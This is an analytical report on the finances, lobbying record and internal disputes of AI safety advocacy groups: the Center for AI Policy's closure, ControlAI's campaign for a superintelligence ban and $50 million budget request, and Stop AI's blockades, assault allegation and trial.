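| First year as a whole | Five or fewer full-time employees for most of it | Income of $673,200, spending of $301,500 |
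| Second half of 2024 | A fundraising director from October | $288,000 recommended by SFF |
| January 2025 | Ten | Budget of about $133,000 a month |
| May 2025 | The communications director leaves; others look for new jobs | About $150,000 in cash |

Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher, co-founded the group and ran it at first, then left in the spring of 2024. Green-Lowe, a lawyer with experience in product safety cases, had joined as legislative director and took over as executive director. It was his first formal leadership job. He kept his legislative duties, recruited and managed the staff, and wrote every funding application until the fundraising director arrived. The group averaged about six full-time positions over its life.

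He wanted a mix of people who understood AI risk and people who knew Washington, and he wanted them to teach each other. The lobbying team included former aides to a Republican and a Democratic member of Congress.

Impala, a database of nonprofits, has figures from one of the group's tax filings, listed under 2024 with a fiscal year starting on 1 June. They almost certainly cover the group's first year, from June 2023 to May 2024, because the year's surplus of $371,700 equals the group's entire net assets, so it must have started the year with nothing. The group had spent less than half of its income and was in good financial health.

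According to a computer-generated summary on the same page, no single funder provided half or more of the group's revenue. If this is correct and refers to the same year, the largest funder gave less than $337,000.

The source of the first gifts is not entirely clear. The group credited Lightspeed Grants, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published list of Lightspeed recommendations does not include it. The money may have been listed under another name, possibly as the $250,000 for Campaign for Responsible AI. That entry would fit the group's purpose and first-year income, but no direct evidence connects the two.

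The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant in the second half of 2024, made up of a $10,000 speculation grant and a further $278,000, is the only large gift to the group with a published amount. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) estimated how the same panel would have distributed more money. The Center for AI Policy would have received none of an extra $5 million and $90,000 of an extra $10 million. The panel evidently thought that the group deserved support, but that many others would make better use of additional money.

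That page includes amounts below $100,000 only if they are at least a tenth of what the applicant requested. The group's basic request was therefore at most about $900,000, and SFF had recommended at least about a third of it.

There are no published accounts for the second year, so the group's income and spending can only be estimated roughly. Its reserves fell from about $372,000 at the end of May 2024 to $150,000 in early May 2025, so it spent about $222,000 more than it received. If it spent at half its final rate until December and at the full rate from January, its spending came to about $1 million over those eleven months and its income to just under $800,000. On that estimate, SFF supplied more than a third of its income.

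On this estimate, the $1.6 million budget was about twice what the group had raised over the previous year. Even if the group had been paying for a full team since June 2024, its income over the eleven months could not have been much above $1.2 million, so donations had to increase to cover the budget.

### Thirty days to find the money

In May 2025, Green-Lowe wrote on the EA Forum that the group would have to close unless it received more money within 30 days. He set no target for the appeal but called $1.6 million a year the bare minimum for the existing team.

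About 93% of this budget was for salaries and health insurance, which came to nearly $150,000 a person. Events took about 3%, office space 2% and other administration 2%. Green-Lowe considered these salaries well below the market rate for experienced people in Washington. The group had tried paying less in 2024, and the candidates it attracted had "serious and obvious problems".

He also saw no sensible way to shrink the group. Its two lobbyists already had to cover 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. They needed policy experts to answer technical questions and organisers to show that the group represented part of the public. When the group had lacked some of these staff, congressional offices asked whom it represented and whom it had consulted, and it lost credibility when it had no good answer.

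PauseAI US, by contrast, could have shrunk to one person. The $100,000 that rescued it would have funded the Center for AI Policy for about three weeks.

The group still had five possible sources of significant money:

| Source | Difficulty | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| FLI | Very competitive | Decision in June |
| SFF | Planned to limit its grants to 501(c)(4)s | Payment in September or October |
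| Siegel Foundation | Had not yet agreed to accept an application | Towards the end of 2025, if at all |
| A private donor | Had pledged money to a sister 501(c)(3), which was waiting for the tax authority | Unknown |
| Manifund | Donations for one project, on chemical and biological risks from AI, in competition with dozens of others | Uncertain |

Most of this money could not arrive before the group ran out of cash. Green-Lowe expected that even generous contributions from all five sources would barely cover the year's costs and leave nothing for 2026.

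Tax status caused some of these difficulties. The private donor's gift depended on the new charity, and the money might have arrived in time if the group had set the charity up in 2023. But SFF still supported other lobbying groups in its 2025 round, so its limit was not a ban.

Eight others had already declined: Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, MIRI, the blogger Scott Alexander and the donor JueYan Zhang. Two had links to the group. Alexander had been an SFF recommender in 2024 on the track that supplied most of the group's grant, and Impala's record lists MIRI's president, Nate Soares, as a member of the group's board. But MIRI is not mainly a grantmaker, so its refusal is weak evidence of what Soares thought of the group.

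That left individual donors, who could give up to $10,000 through the group's website and had to contact the director to give more. A $10,000 gift would pay for a little over two days of the group's work.

The appeal therefore had a coordination problem. A gift would achieve very little if it only helped pay for the group's last week, so giving was worthwhile only if many other people gave too. Manifund's minimum for pledges can reduce this risk, but the group's proposal there was for a single project and could not have funded the whole team.

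As with PauseAI US, readers had to decide how much weight to give the refusals. One commenter was wary because funders usually know things the public doesn't and have little reason to publish criticism. The commenter wanted to know whether the group had offended people, crowded out better advocates or proposed unrealistic policies, all of which are hard to judge from outside.

Green-Lowe accepted these criteria. He wrote that if a funder had told him the group failed on one of them, he would probably have accepted that the money was better spent elsewhere. But the funders had given him only their overall conclusion that other groups were a better use of money, so he could not answer the criticism and small donors could not check whether the funders were right.

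The group had waited a long time before asking the public for money. A critic complained that its work was hard to verify and that it should have communicated with potential donors earlier. Green-Lowe conceded that posting on the forums sooner might have been better, and said public fundraising had been a last resort because he had never expected it to raise much.

He rejected the rest of the complaint. The group published a weekly newsletter, sent donors a detailed annual report and held events open to anyone. In March 2024 he had also sent this critic a 15-page estimate of the group's effect in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of human catastrophe.

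There is no public record of how much individuals gave. In *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, a September 2025 post-mortem, the former employee thanks Michael Dickens and Peter McCluskey for doing their best for the group at the end, but gives no amounts. The group closed at about the time its existing cash was due to run out, so the appeal cannot have raised enough to make much difference.

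The group's last newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, announced the closure. "Our small and hard-working nonprofit is essentially closed for the foreseeable future", wrote Jakub Kraus, who had been with the group almost from the start. He added that new donations might still revive it and that it might continue to support a few small projects. In the group's last normal week, the staff had finished estimating what the model bill would cost the government and companies to implement.

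The group had $150,000 in cash at the time of its appeal, before it paid the staff for May. Green-Lowe planned to use whatever remained at the end of the month to pay for unused holiday, unexpected bills and an operations manager to close the company properly. The $150,000 is sometimes given as the money the group had left, but the final balance was probably much smaller.

### What 406 meetings show

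By the time of the appeal, the Center for AI Policy had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, most of them in its second year. It had also hosted 20 events, published 14 research papers and appeared in 46 news stories. Based on the spending estimate above, this work cost about $1.3 million over two years.

A meeting alone is weak evidence of influence, because congressional offices often meet with a group once or twice out of politeness. Green-Lowe acknowledged this and pointed to stronger signs of interest. Senior staff met with the group repeatedly and asked for its advice. Several offices invited proposals for the annual defence and spending bills, and the group submitted fifteen.

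The best evidence of the group's influence is that three congressional offices accepted its changes to their draft bills. The changes would have given a safety office more powers, protected the financial independence of safety officials, and assigned new powers to agencies that could use them effectively. None of the bills passed. The group kept the offices' names confidential, as is customary in Washington, so outsiders cannot check how much the edits mattered or whether somebody else suggested the same ones.

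Its public endorsements are easier to verify. Three offices quoted the group in press releases for their bills. It was also the only listed supporter of a bill that would have provided $5 million for ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers. That bill did not pass either, but the lack of other listed supporters suggests that the group did work others had neglected.

The group also endorsed two candidates for Congress who promised to work on AI safety. One of them, the Republican Tom Kean Jr., later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security commitments, in language that resembled the group's candidate questionnaire. This may be a sign of the group's influence, but Kean was already interested in AI safety when it endorsed him.

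The claim about press coverage is weaker. Green-Lowe credited the group with helping to shift coverage of AI safety advocates from suspicion of their billionaire funders to interest in their proposals. A reviewer of the former employee's post-mortem suggested that coverage changed because journalists had at first seen AI safety groups as the dominant force in AI policy, then moved on to the industry once it was clear that companies had more power. The former employee found this fairly convincing.

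The group had only just begun its grassroots work. In February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to Congress to demonstrate the risks of AI to staff, and Representative Bill Foster toured the exhibits for half an hour. It expanded the network to 25 colleges and planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that autumn, but it closed before then.

*The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, a former employee's account, says nobody really knows whether the group had any impact. The group was preparing for a future opportunity, such as a serious AI accident, after which Congress might suddenly want a ready-made law from people it already trusted. Green-Lowe thought advocates had missed such an opportunity in spring 2023, when Congress was alarmed about AI but they had no concrete bill or political network. If this theory was right, most of the benefit was still to come, and the closure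 wasted much of the earlier spending.

The theory also made the group hard to evaluate. One major donor told Green-Lowe that it tried to estimate how much good a proposed law would do and how close it had come to passing. Green-Lowe did not see why this should count against a group whose bill was unlikely to pass but would do far more good than the alternatives. In principle he was right, because a bill that would do ten times as much good as another has the higher expected benefit if it is more than a tenth as likely to pass. But the model bill had not come close to passing, so a donor who looked at the group's progress so far would have found almost none.

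### Why the money stopped

The former employee and the executive director agree that the group closed for lack of money and that funders set too high a bar for advocacy. They disagree about how much the group itself was to blame.

The post-mortem's main criticism is that the group hired too quickly. Some employees did not suit their roles, and the team lacked important skills, including technical expertise. A reorganisation helped but left some people in jobs that did not match their background. The staff also had no clear shared direction and developed different ideas of how to pursue the mission. The former employee thinks this contributed to two founding members leaving early and would not blame a funder for counting it against the group.

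One person said they left because they had become less hopeful that Congress would pass significant legislation within a few years, were not excited about the team, and did not think advocacy suited them. Only the second reason is clearly about how the group was run.

The former employee at first blamed funders more. While preparing *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, they heard from several people familiar with AI safety funding that the group's own shortcomings were the main problem, and gave these more weight as a result. Other advocacy organisations had started up without any public sign of money trouble, which supports that view. But the former employee had little to do with fundraising and was relying on what others said. None of the people they heard from thought the group had done more harm than good.

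Green-Lowe denied that poor planning had caused the deficit. In 2024 it took him about 80 hours to find and recruit an employee, and about one hour to raise the money for that person's annual pay. He concluded that people were scarcer than money, and hired every suitable candidate as soon as he could. Funding then fell by more than half in 2025. He called the team's size modest and conservative given the money that had seemed available.

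The former employee partly agrees, and doubts that slower growth was the obvious choice when donors were so eager. But the group relied on a few donors, had no guaranteed income, and was still expanding when most of its costs depended on gifts that nobody had promised. A team of five or six could have run for about twice as long on the same cash. If it had kept the surplus from its first year, it could perhaps have lasted until SFF paid its 2025 grants in the autumn. Green-Lowe objects that such a small team would have lobbied badly, and the group's experience in 2024 partly supports this.

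The director, Green-Lowe, attributed the change in funders' attitudes to Larsen's departure. Green-Lowe wrote that Larsen had lost interest "mostly for private reasons" and that funders had relied far too heavily on this one fact because they had no formal criteria for judging grants. A reader who favoured the same explanation pointed out that Larsen was well connected in AI safety, so donors may have been giving to someone they already trusted.

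Larsen's reasons sound less private in the director's fuller account. By that account, he had found political change harder than expected and thought the group was too weak to succeed in the short time before superintelligence arrived. The daily work also did not suit his skills in research and forecasting. The first two reasons bear directly on whether the group was worth funding. Green-Lowe agreed that the group would most likely fail, but thought even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe justified the cost.

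The timing does not fit this explanation very well either. Larsen left in spring 2024, and SFF's panel still recommended a grant in the second half of that year. His departure may have mattered more once donors had seen a year of work under new leadership, or as word of the internal disagreements spread. Some funders told Green-Lowe that third parties had advised them against the group, so private opinions clearly contributed.

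Other funders told him that they no longer saw politics as an effective way to make AI safer. This would have counted against any lobbying group, however well run. The refusals probably had several causes, and funders gave too few details to tell how many refusals a better-managed group could have avoided.

### The search for a successor

The former employee called for a "CAIP 2.0", a lobbying group that would speak openly about catastrophic risk and promote a law strong enough to reduce it. When *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* appeared, its author knew of no other advocacy organisation that was developing such a law in detail. The Secure AI Project worked on state legislation, Americans for Responsible Innovation concentrated on more moderate federal bills, and PauseAI US wanted a treaty.

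No one appears to have since founded a direct successor or adopted the model bill. Some of the bill's ideas have returned in other forms. For example, Sanders's bill of September 2026 would also create a federal regulator, but it includes the kind of ban and pause that the Center for AI Policy had thought would end a conversation with Congress.

Before leaving, the former employee assembled a package of internal documents for any successor group and offered to put its founders in touch with the old team. Suitable founders may be hard to find. Someone familiar with the field thought a successor would need a leader who knew a great deal about catastrophic risks and had already changed policy in Washington or influenced public opinion, ideally with significant management experience. Few people have all of this, so the best team might be a pair. Several people told the former employee that they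 were excited by the idea of a new group. The former employee planned to save part of their own donations to help start one.

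## ControlAI: lobbying legislators for a ban on superintelligence

ControlAI wants an international ban on superintelligence. It started briefing the US Congress in mid-2025, around the time the Center for AI Policy closed, and had already spent half a year lobbying the British Parliament, where it began with no contacts. In April 2026 it told donors that it needed about $50 million a year for a realistic chance of getting a ban. It is much larger than any of the PauseAI groups, but it did not disclose its income or name its donors in its funding appeal.

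### From a cold email to a public statement

ControlAI's staff write to legislators they have never met and ask for a meeting. At the meeting, they explain that leading AI researchers and company heads have warned of human extinction from AI. Most of the legislators have never heard of these warnings. The staff then ask the legislator to sign a public statement, and later ask for more, such as a speech, an article or an amendment.

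Miotti, Amadori and Alfour's *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* compares ControlAI's lobbying to the way companies manage sales (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Each stage has a number that staff try to raise, so a recent graduate can do the work without contacts or unusual political judgement. In the UK, for example, ControlAI had counted 21 public declarations by legislators it had briefed. A declaration counts only if it mentions extinction or preventing superintelligence. ControlAI would treat it as a failure if an employee got a politician to talk about job losses.

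The British statement asks for less than ControlAI wants, because it does not mention a ban. It warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. A legislator who only wanted companies to be licensed could sign it, so the signatures show concern about superintelligence and support for strict regulation, but not necessarily support for a ban. ControlAI has since started a campaign in Canada that does ask for a ban.

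ControlAI also has online tools that help people write to their representatives. By April 2026, about 30,000 people had used them to send more than 200,000 messages, mostly in the United States. In Britain, meetings have led to signatures far more often than emails have. About half of ControlAI's meetings with legislators who had not yet signed led to a signature. ControlAI credits the more than 10,000 emails sent by its British subscribers with five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 sent.

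PauseAI argues that briefings achieve little unless organised voters support them. ControlAI seems to agree at least partly, since it now recruits supporters into local "Citizens Chapters". About 2,000 people have said they are willing to spend five minutes a week on small tasks for the campaign.

### Results by country

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, has the most detailed recent figures, which run to 5 May 2026. The German figure is an estimate based on ControlAI's own totals in March and April.

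| Country | Staff lobbying there | Briefings | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | About 3 | More than 160 meetings | 125 signatories, two debates in the House of Lords, one amendment tabled |
| Canada | 1 | 100 lawmakers | Several parliamentary hearings |
| US | 1 to 2 | 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices | No signatures reported |
| Germany | 1 | At least 11 or so lawmakers | None reported |

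On its page about its American work, ControlAI gives a total of more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and staff since mid-2025.

ControlAI's best evidence that its method works without experienced lobbyists comes from Canada, where its one employee had never worked in policy. The hearings that followed included testimony from ControlAI, MIRI and FLI, so other groups with similar aims also benefited.

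In Britain, 93 of the signatories sit at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sit in the devolved legislatures. In March 2026 one signatory, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, which ControlAI had helped to draft, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by early May.

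lgonza and the co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and judged it among the fastest. ControlAI gained about 94 signatories a year. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, gained about 45. But the advantage disappears if only MPs count. ControlAI had about 46 MPs after sixteen months, or 35 a year, and Zero Hour's 192 MPs over five and a half years come to the same rate. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in a single year.

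In ControlAI's favour, climate change and the EU were already familiar subjects with many supporters in Parliament, while superintelligence was not. The comparison still doesn't establish its conclusion that ControlAI is among the most cost-effective places to give for anyone worried about extinction, because that would require evidence that signatures lead to laws. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff founded. They disclosed this and let ControlAI comment on a draft.

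According to the same comparison, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with British ministers about AI from late 2024 to the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. ControlAI has mostly reached backbenchers, who can ask questions and propose amendments but do not decide government policy.

By September 2026, there were bills to ban superintelligence in both countries (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). There is no direct evidence that ControlAI's briefings led to the bills, and lawmakers had other reasons to act. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) noted that people in industry and government were already calling for a pause on the most advanced development.

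### Ties to Conjecture

ControlAI began in October 2023. Its leaders came largely from Conjecture, a London company that tried to build a business from its AI safety work. Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, co-founded and ran Conjecture. Gabriel Alfour, who helped write the request for $50 million, also co-founded the company. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, had led Conjecture's policy work.

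ControlAI ran three campaigns in quick succession up to mid-2024, including one against deepfakes. At the end of that year it narrowed its focus to extinction risk from superintelligence and began contacting British legislators. There is no direct evidence that Conjecture supported the early campaigns or that its investors gave to ControlAI. Conjecture is an obvious candidate, though, because it had money from investors and could have lent staff or office space without making a grant.

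The connection may have helped indirectly. Leahy and Alfour had already raised money from technology investors, so they probably knew people who could afford six-figure gifts. That would have been a large advantage over the PauseAI groups, whose founders had to look for donors on public forums.

It would be useful to know whether Conjecture funded the campaign, because it may have had a commercial interest in a ban on superintelligence. The company worked on AI systems with deliberately limited abilities, so a ban would have hurt it less than OpenAI or Google. Nothing suggests that this interest motivated the campaign, but PauseAI UK asks its larger donors to declare interests of this kind.

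### What is known about the money

ControlAI's British entity is Secure Future Research Ltd, according to the group's *Privacy Policy*. The company is a nonprofit but not a registered charity. The American entity is a 501(c)(4). Donors therefore get no tax deduction in either country.

Both legal forms also allow ControlAI to keep its donors private. A small British company can leave its income, spending and donors' names out of its public accounts. A US 501(c)(4) must make its annual tax return public, including its total income, spending and the pay of senior staff, but it can leave donors' names out of the public copy.

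Other campaigners have faced criticism for this kind of secrecy. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* objected to the use of a 501(c)(4) to obscure who funded the AI safety side's election spending. It pointed out that the main opposing political committee, Leading the Future, disclosed all of its donors, although that committee also funds a nonprofit that almost certainly has undisclosed donors. ControlAI is a lobbying group, not an election committee, but legislators have a similar reason to want to know who pays for its briefings.

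Neither the request for $50 million nor Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) gives ControlAI's income or largest donor for any year, so it is impossible to calculate its donor concentration or runway. Miotti says only that the budget was small compared with the scale of the problem. Staff numbers are available from 2025, when ControlAI had fewer than 15 people.

Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, put ControlAI's total budget at about ten times PauseAI's. Based on PauseAI's past spending and its survival budget, that would be roughly $2 million to $3 million a year.

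The other estimate is based on costs. Fifteen employees at the Center for AI Policy's rate of nearly $150,000 each would cost about $2.2 million, and British salaries are usually lower. Americans had seen ControlAI's material about 200 million times, counting advertisements and unpaid posts. ControlAI uses an average YouTube price of $9 per thousand views in its own planning, and at that price the views would have cost $1.8 million if all had been paid. Since some views were free and the team had fewer than 15 people, a total of $2 million to $3 million a year is plausible.

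ControlAI invites individuals considering donations of $100,000 or more to get in touch, and says it is not set up to receive smaller ones. This suggests that, at least by 2026, its budget did not come from many small gifts. Twenty to thirty gifts of $100,000 would cover the estimated budget, and so could one or two very large gifts.

The remaining possible funders are rich individuals and institutions, and the evidence does not show which. SFF's main rounds gave ControlAI nothing through 2025. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a natural ally, and it endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside ControlAI and PauseAI. But trade unions and religious organisations endorsed it too, and a shared endorsement is not evidence of funding. FLI's *2025 grants* lists only some of the institutional grants it made that year, so the list cannot rule out a grant to ControlAI.

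By turning away small gifts, ControlAI saves administrative work but gives up income that it is unusually well placed to raise. Its mailing list had more than 200,000 people in May 2026. If one in a hundred gave $10 a month, ControlAI would receive $240,000 a year, about a tenth of its estimated budget. That would not make up for the loss of a major donor, but it would pay for a few staff.

### What $50 million would buy

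Miotti and his two co-writers published their request on 21 April 2026. They described the $50 million as a very rough estimate of what a serious attempt would cost and gave a range of $30 million to $80 million. The $50 million would be about 17 to 25 times the estimated current budget.

| Area | Spring 2026 | With $50 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | 1 to 2 staff | About 18 staff |
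| US state legislatures | – | About 6 staff |
| UK | About 3 policy advisers | More than three times the current effort |
| Other countries | One employee each in Canada and Germany | The current British effort, repeated in every other G7 country and the EU institutions |
| Views of its material in the US | About 200 million | About 2 billion |
| Mailing list | 180,000 | 2 million |

Around $16 million would go to advertising. The rest would also pay for organisers to support local groups, lawyers and researchers to draft bills, and staff to brief journalists and other public figures. Another $5 million would put one or two people in each of many more countries. At $500 million, ControlAI would double or triple its American policy staff, pay salaries closer to those of AI companies, and fund other organisations that shared its principles.

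Some of these targets look optimistic. Miotti and colleagues say that 18 people could in principle meet every member of Congress within three to six months. But they report that about one employee had briefed 18 members in five months, and at that rate 18 people would need a little over eight months to reach all 535. lgonza says briefing the same 18 members took 1.2 full-time staff nine months, which would mean about a year and a half for all of Congress. New staff might work faster, since they would start with better materials and a list of foreign supporters, but the first members to accept a meeting are probably the easiest to get.

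The advertising estimate depends heavily on price. At the prices ControlAI considers plausible, $16 million buys from 700 million to 5.3 billion views. In a cautious case of 800 million views, the average American adult would see the message about three times, but ControlAI assumes people need to see it at least seven to ten times to remember it. It would therefore have to concentrate on part of the public, and could reach a tenth of adults about 30 times each.

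The larger mailing list is only valuable if the new subscribers are nearly as committed as the old ones. About 2% of the current 180,000 subscribers, or 3,600 people, contact a lawmaker when ControlAI asks them to. At the same rate, a list of 2 million would yield 40,000 people. If the rate fell by a factor of ten, it would yield 4,000, hardly more than now, but ControlAI is confident that the rate would not fall that far.

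### The 10% estimate

The request first appeared on the forum LessWrong as *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*. A budget of $500 million was supposed to raise the chance to about 30%. Readers objected that these probabilities came mostly from gut feeling, as the writers admitted in a footnote. One asked for a record of accurate forecasts, such as past predictions of what a programme would cost and achieve. Another said the writers gave no reason to believe 30% rather than 3% or 0.3%.

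ControlAI changed the title. One of the writers explained that two of them had guessed separately and both had arrived at figures near 10% and 30%. This is weak support, because colleagues who share the same plan and information are likely to make similar mistakes.

The footnote does list six conditions that would all have to hold:

1. ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while it grows very fast.
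2. Its cautious estimates of costs and results turn out to be right.
3. The method works at the larger scale, and donors keep paying if a ban takes more than a year.
4. Superintelligence becomes one of the ten most prominent political issues in the United States and two or three other major countries.
5. Governments act on an accurate understanding of the danger and don't settle for ineffective measures.
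6. The major powers join a ban, or a coalition becomes strong enough to stop those that refuse.

The conditions would need to average about 68% each, given the earlier ones, for the total to be 10%. If each had a 50% chance, the total would be 1.6%. The last three conditions look much harder than the first three, so 10% seems too high. A donor who thinks extinction is likely could still find a 1% chance worth $50 million. By ControlAI's own numbers, the first $50 million is also the best value, because it adds ten percentage points at $5 million each, while the next $450 million adds twenty at $22.5 million each.

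One critic on LessWrong thought the campaign could make matters worse. The critic argued that warnings about AI had helped persuade the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic to build it themselves, and that politicians who learn how powerful AI could become may want it for military and social control. In the critic's view, only a mass movement prepared to overrule people at the top could prevent this.

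One of ControlAI's writers replied that entrepreneurs start companies and researchers do research, so the founders' behaviour was weak evidence of how governments would act, since many people share decisions there and caution is more likely to prevail. The writer also argued that nobody had proposed a way to get a lasting global ban without widespread awareness of the danger. Even if so, this does not answer the critic, because spreading awareness could be necessary for a ban and still make an arms race more likely in the meantime. That risk is probably smaller than in 2023, because governments already treat AI as a strategic technology.

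### Whether donors paid

Donors had not met the request by June 2026, when Fournes put ControlAI's budget at ten times PauseAI's. A budget of $50 million would have been at least 160 times PauseAI's. It is not known whether large gifts arrived later in the year.

Raising $50 million a year would take 500 donors giving $100,000 each annually. A few very rich people or large institutions are a more realistic source, but not many could afford it. The request is larger than the total SFF recommended in grants in 2025.

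## Stop AI and newer grassroots campaigns

Stop AI campaigns for a permanent ban on superintelligence by blocking the doors of AI companies and accepting arrest. The total it has raised is unknown. In November 2025 the group accused a co-founder of assaulting a member who had refused to give him access to the group's funds. In June 2026 a jury convicted one of its lead organisers over a blockade. Several newer groups are trying to win public support by less risky means, and little is known about their funding either.

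### A group that breaks the law on purpose

Sam Kirchner and others who had met on PauseAI's Discord server started Stop AI in 2024. They found PauseAI too timid because it does not let volunteers trespass, block streets or stop people from going to work. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares Stop AI's methods to those of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, two British climate groups.

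In October 2024, an organiser set out the group's plan in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*. Kirchner and another co-founder, Guido Reichstadter, would sit in front of the gate at OpenAI's San Francisco office until police arrested them, and return after each release until a court kept them in custody. At their trial they would plead necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. The organiser hoped that winning would let them keep blocking AI offices and data centres freely.

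A reader objected to this plan, pointing out that police often release peaceful protesters without a trial, that an acquittal in a trial court does not bind other courts, and that Californian appeals are slow. The reader also raised a risk the organiser had not considered, apparently a civil lawsuit. The organiser replied that Kirchner had no money to hand over anyway.

The necessity defence is also hard to win. In California, defendants must show, among other things, that they had no adequate legal alternative. A prosecutor can answer that PauseAI US legally lobbies Congress for much the same thing.

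### Living costs and lawyers

Stop AI's money most likely comes from individual gifts. SFF recommended no grants to it in its main rounds through 2025, and neither did Lightspeed Grants. In 2025 a writer on the EA Forum urged readers with well-paid technology jobs to donate to groups that resist AI, including Stop AI, so that more of the groups' staff could work full-time. No public record shows how much this or any other appeal raised.

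Stop AI's spending on living costs is also unknown, but California's minimum wage gives an estimate of what full-time activists would need. A full-time job at that wage paid about $34,000 in 2025, so three activists would cost a little over $100,000 a year, about as much as PauseAI US raised in its 2024 appeal. Stop AI may have spent far less, because volunteers can run a blockade in their spare time.

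Legal costs are even less predictable. A defendant who faces jail and cannot afford a lawyer gets a public defender, at no cost to the group. Wynd Kaufmyn, the organiser convicted in 2026, was represented by Rose Mishaan, but it is not known whether Mishaan charged a fee. Stop AI prefers the necessity defence, which would increase the bill from a paid lawyer if it made the trial longer. Kaufmyn expected the trial to last about ten days if the judge allowed that defence, and less if not. At $400 an hour, ten eight-hour days in court would cost $32,000, before any preparation.

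### Why arrests put donors off

American tax law probably keeps organisations built around blockades from receiving money from most foundations and donor-advised funds. In a 1975 ruling, the US tax authority denied tax-exempt status under both 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) to a nonviolent peace group whose main activity was sponsoring demonstrations at which it urged people to break local laws. An organisation built around blockades would probably be denied it too, and a fiscal sponsor that supported the blockades could put its own status at risk.

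Individuals can still give without a tax deduction, but some have other reasons not to. According to PauseAI UK, employees of AI companies who support a pause already fear retaliation. They would have more to fear if their money helped lock a company's doors. Others may worry about being drawn into a lawsuit. A general donation is unlikely to make the donor liable, but few people giving $100 will check this with a lawyer first.

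Established organisations are also careful about whom they associate with. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, the Center for AI Safety hired the podcast host John Sherman as its director of public engagement in 2025. It parted ways with him after it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risks. Stop AI has always publicly described itself as nonviolent, but a cautious funder may not want to explain to its board how the group differs from people who make such remarks.

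Stop AI's early publicity also put off some likely supporters. In an October 2024 press release, the group put the chance that artificial general intelligence would cause human extinction above 99%. One EA Forum reader objected that only a fringe minority believed this figure, even among people worried about AI, and that the group would look like cranks. The organiser broadly agreed with the criticism of the press release but defended the figure as a long-run risk.

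Disruptive protest groups can still find funders. The Climate Emergency Fund, an American charity, helped fund Just Stop Oil by paying for lawful activities such as recruitment and training. Stop AI has no known backer of this kind.

### The dispute over access to funds

Stop AI elected Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko, as its leader on 28 October 2025. Hall wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner did. According to Hall and Kaufmyn, a planning meeting on 16 November broke down when Kirchner disagreed with the others about the wording for a demonstration.

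Hall alleges that Kirchner confronted him that evening, demanded access to the group's funds, and punched him in the head several times when he refused. Hall says he was worried about how Kirchner might use the money. Kaufmyn did not see the alleged assault, but says she went with Hall to the hospital, where he was examined for concussion. Hall also says Kirchner apologised the next morning but said he no longer believed in nonviolence.

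That week the group publicly accused Kirchner of "assaulting another member who refused to give him access to funds", in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. The group also said that Hall, whom it did not name, feared that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. These are allegations by Kirchner's former colleagues. A journalist tried to get his side but could not reach him. Kirchner had often spoken publicly in favour of nonviolence.

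On 21 November Kirchner posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices the same day. Wired, quoted by Techdirt, reported that OpenAI's security team had told staff there was no indication of an active threat.

By then Kirchner had missed a court hearing over an earlier blockade, and members of the group had found his apartment unlocked and empty. He was still missing in April 2026. That month, Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported that Stop AI and PauseAI were facing questions after an attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Stop AI responded that it had removed Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025 and that its current leaders were deeply committed to nonviolence.

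Reichstadter's position is less clear than that response suggests. In 2025 he spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices, and that December he went to jail for allegedly violating a court order to stay away from OpenAI. He spoke at the group's press conference on the day Kaufmyn's trial began in 2026, and Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* describes him as affiliated with the group at that time.

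It is not known how much money Hall was protecting or who could approve payments. By Hall's account, his refusal kept the money safe, but a group that relies on one person to refuse is vulnerable if that person gives in or is the one who wants to misuse the money. Requiring two people to approve each large payment would cost almost nothing. PauseAI UK's rules on anonymous gifts address a different risk, the source of the money. Donors to a small protest group have reason to ask both where its money comes from and who can spend it.

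### Fourteen days in jail

Kaufmyn helped block OpenAI's headquarters on 22 February 2025. Almost sixteen months later, a jury convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse, according to Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026). San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters could endanger public safety "as a means to an end".

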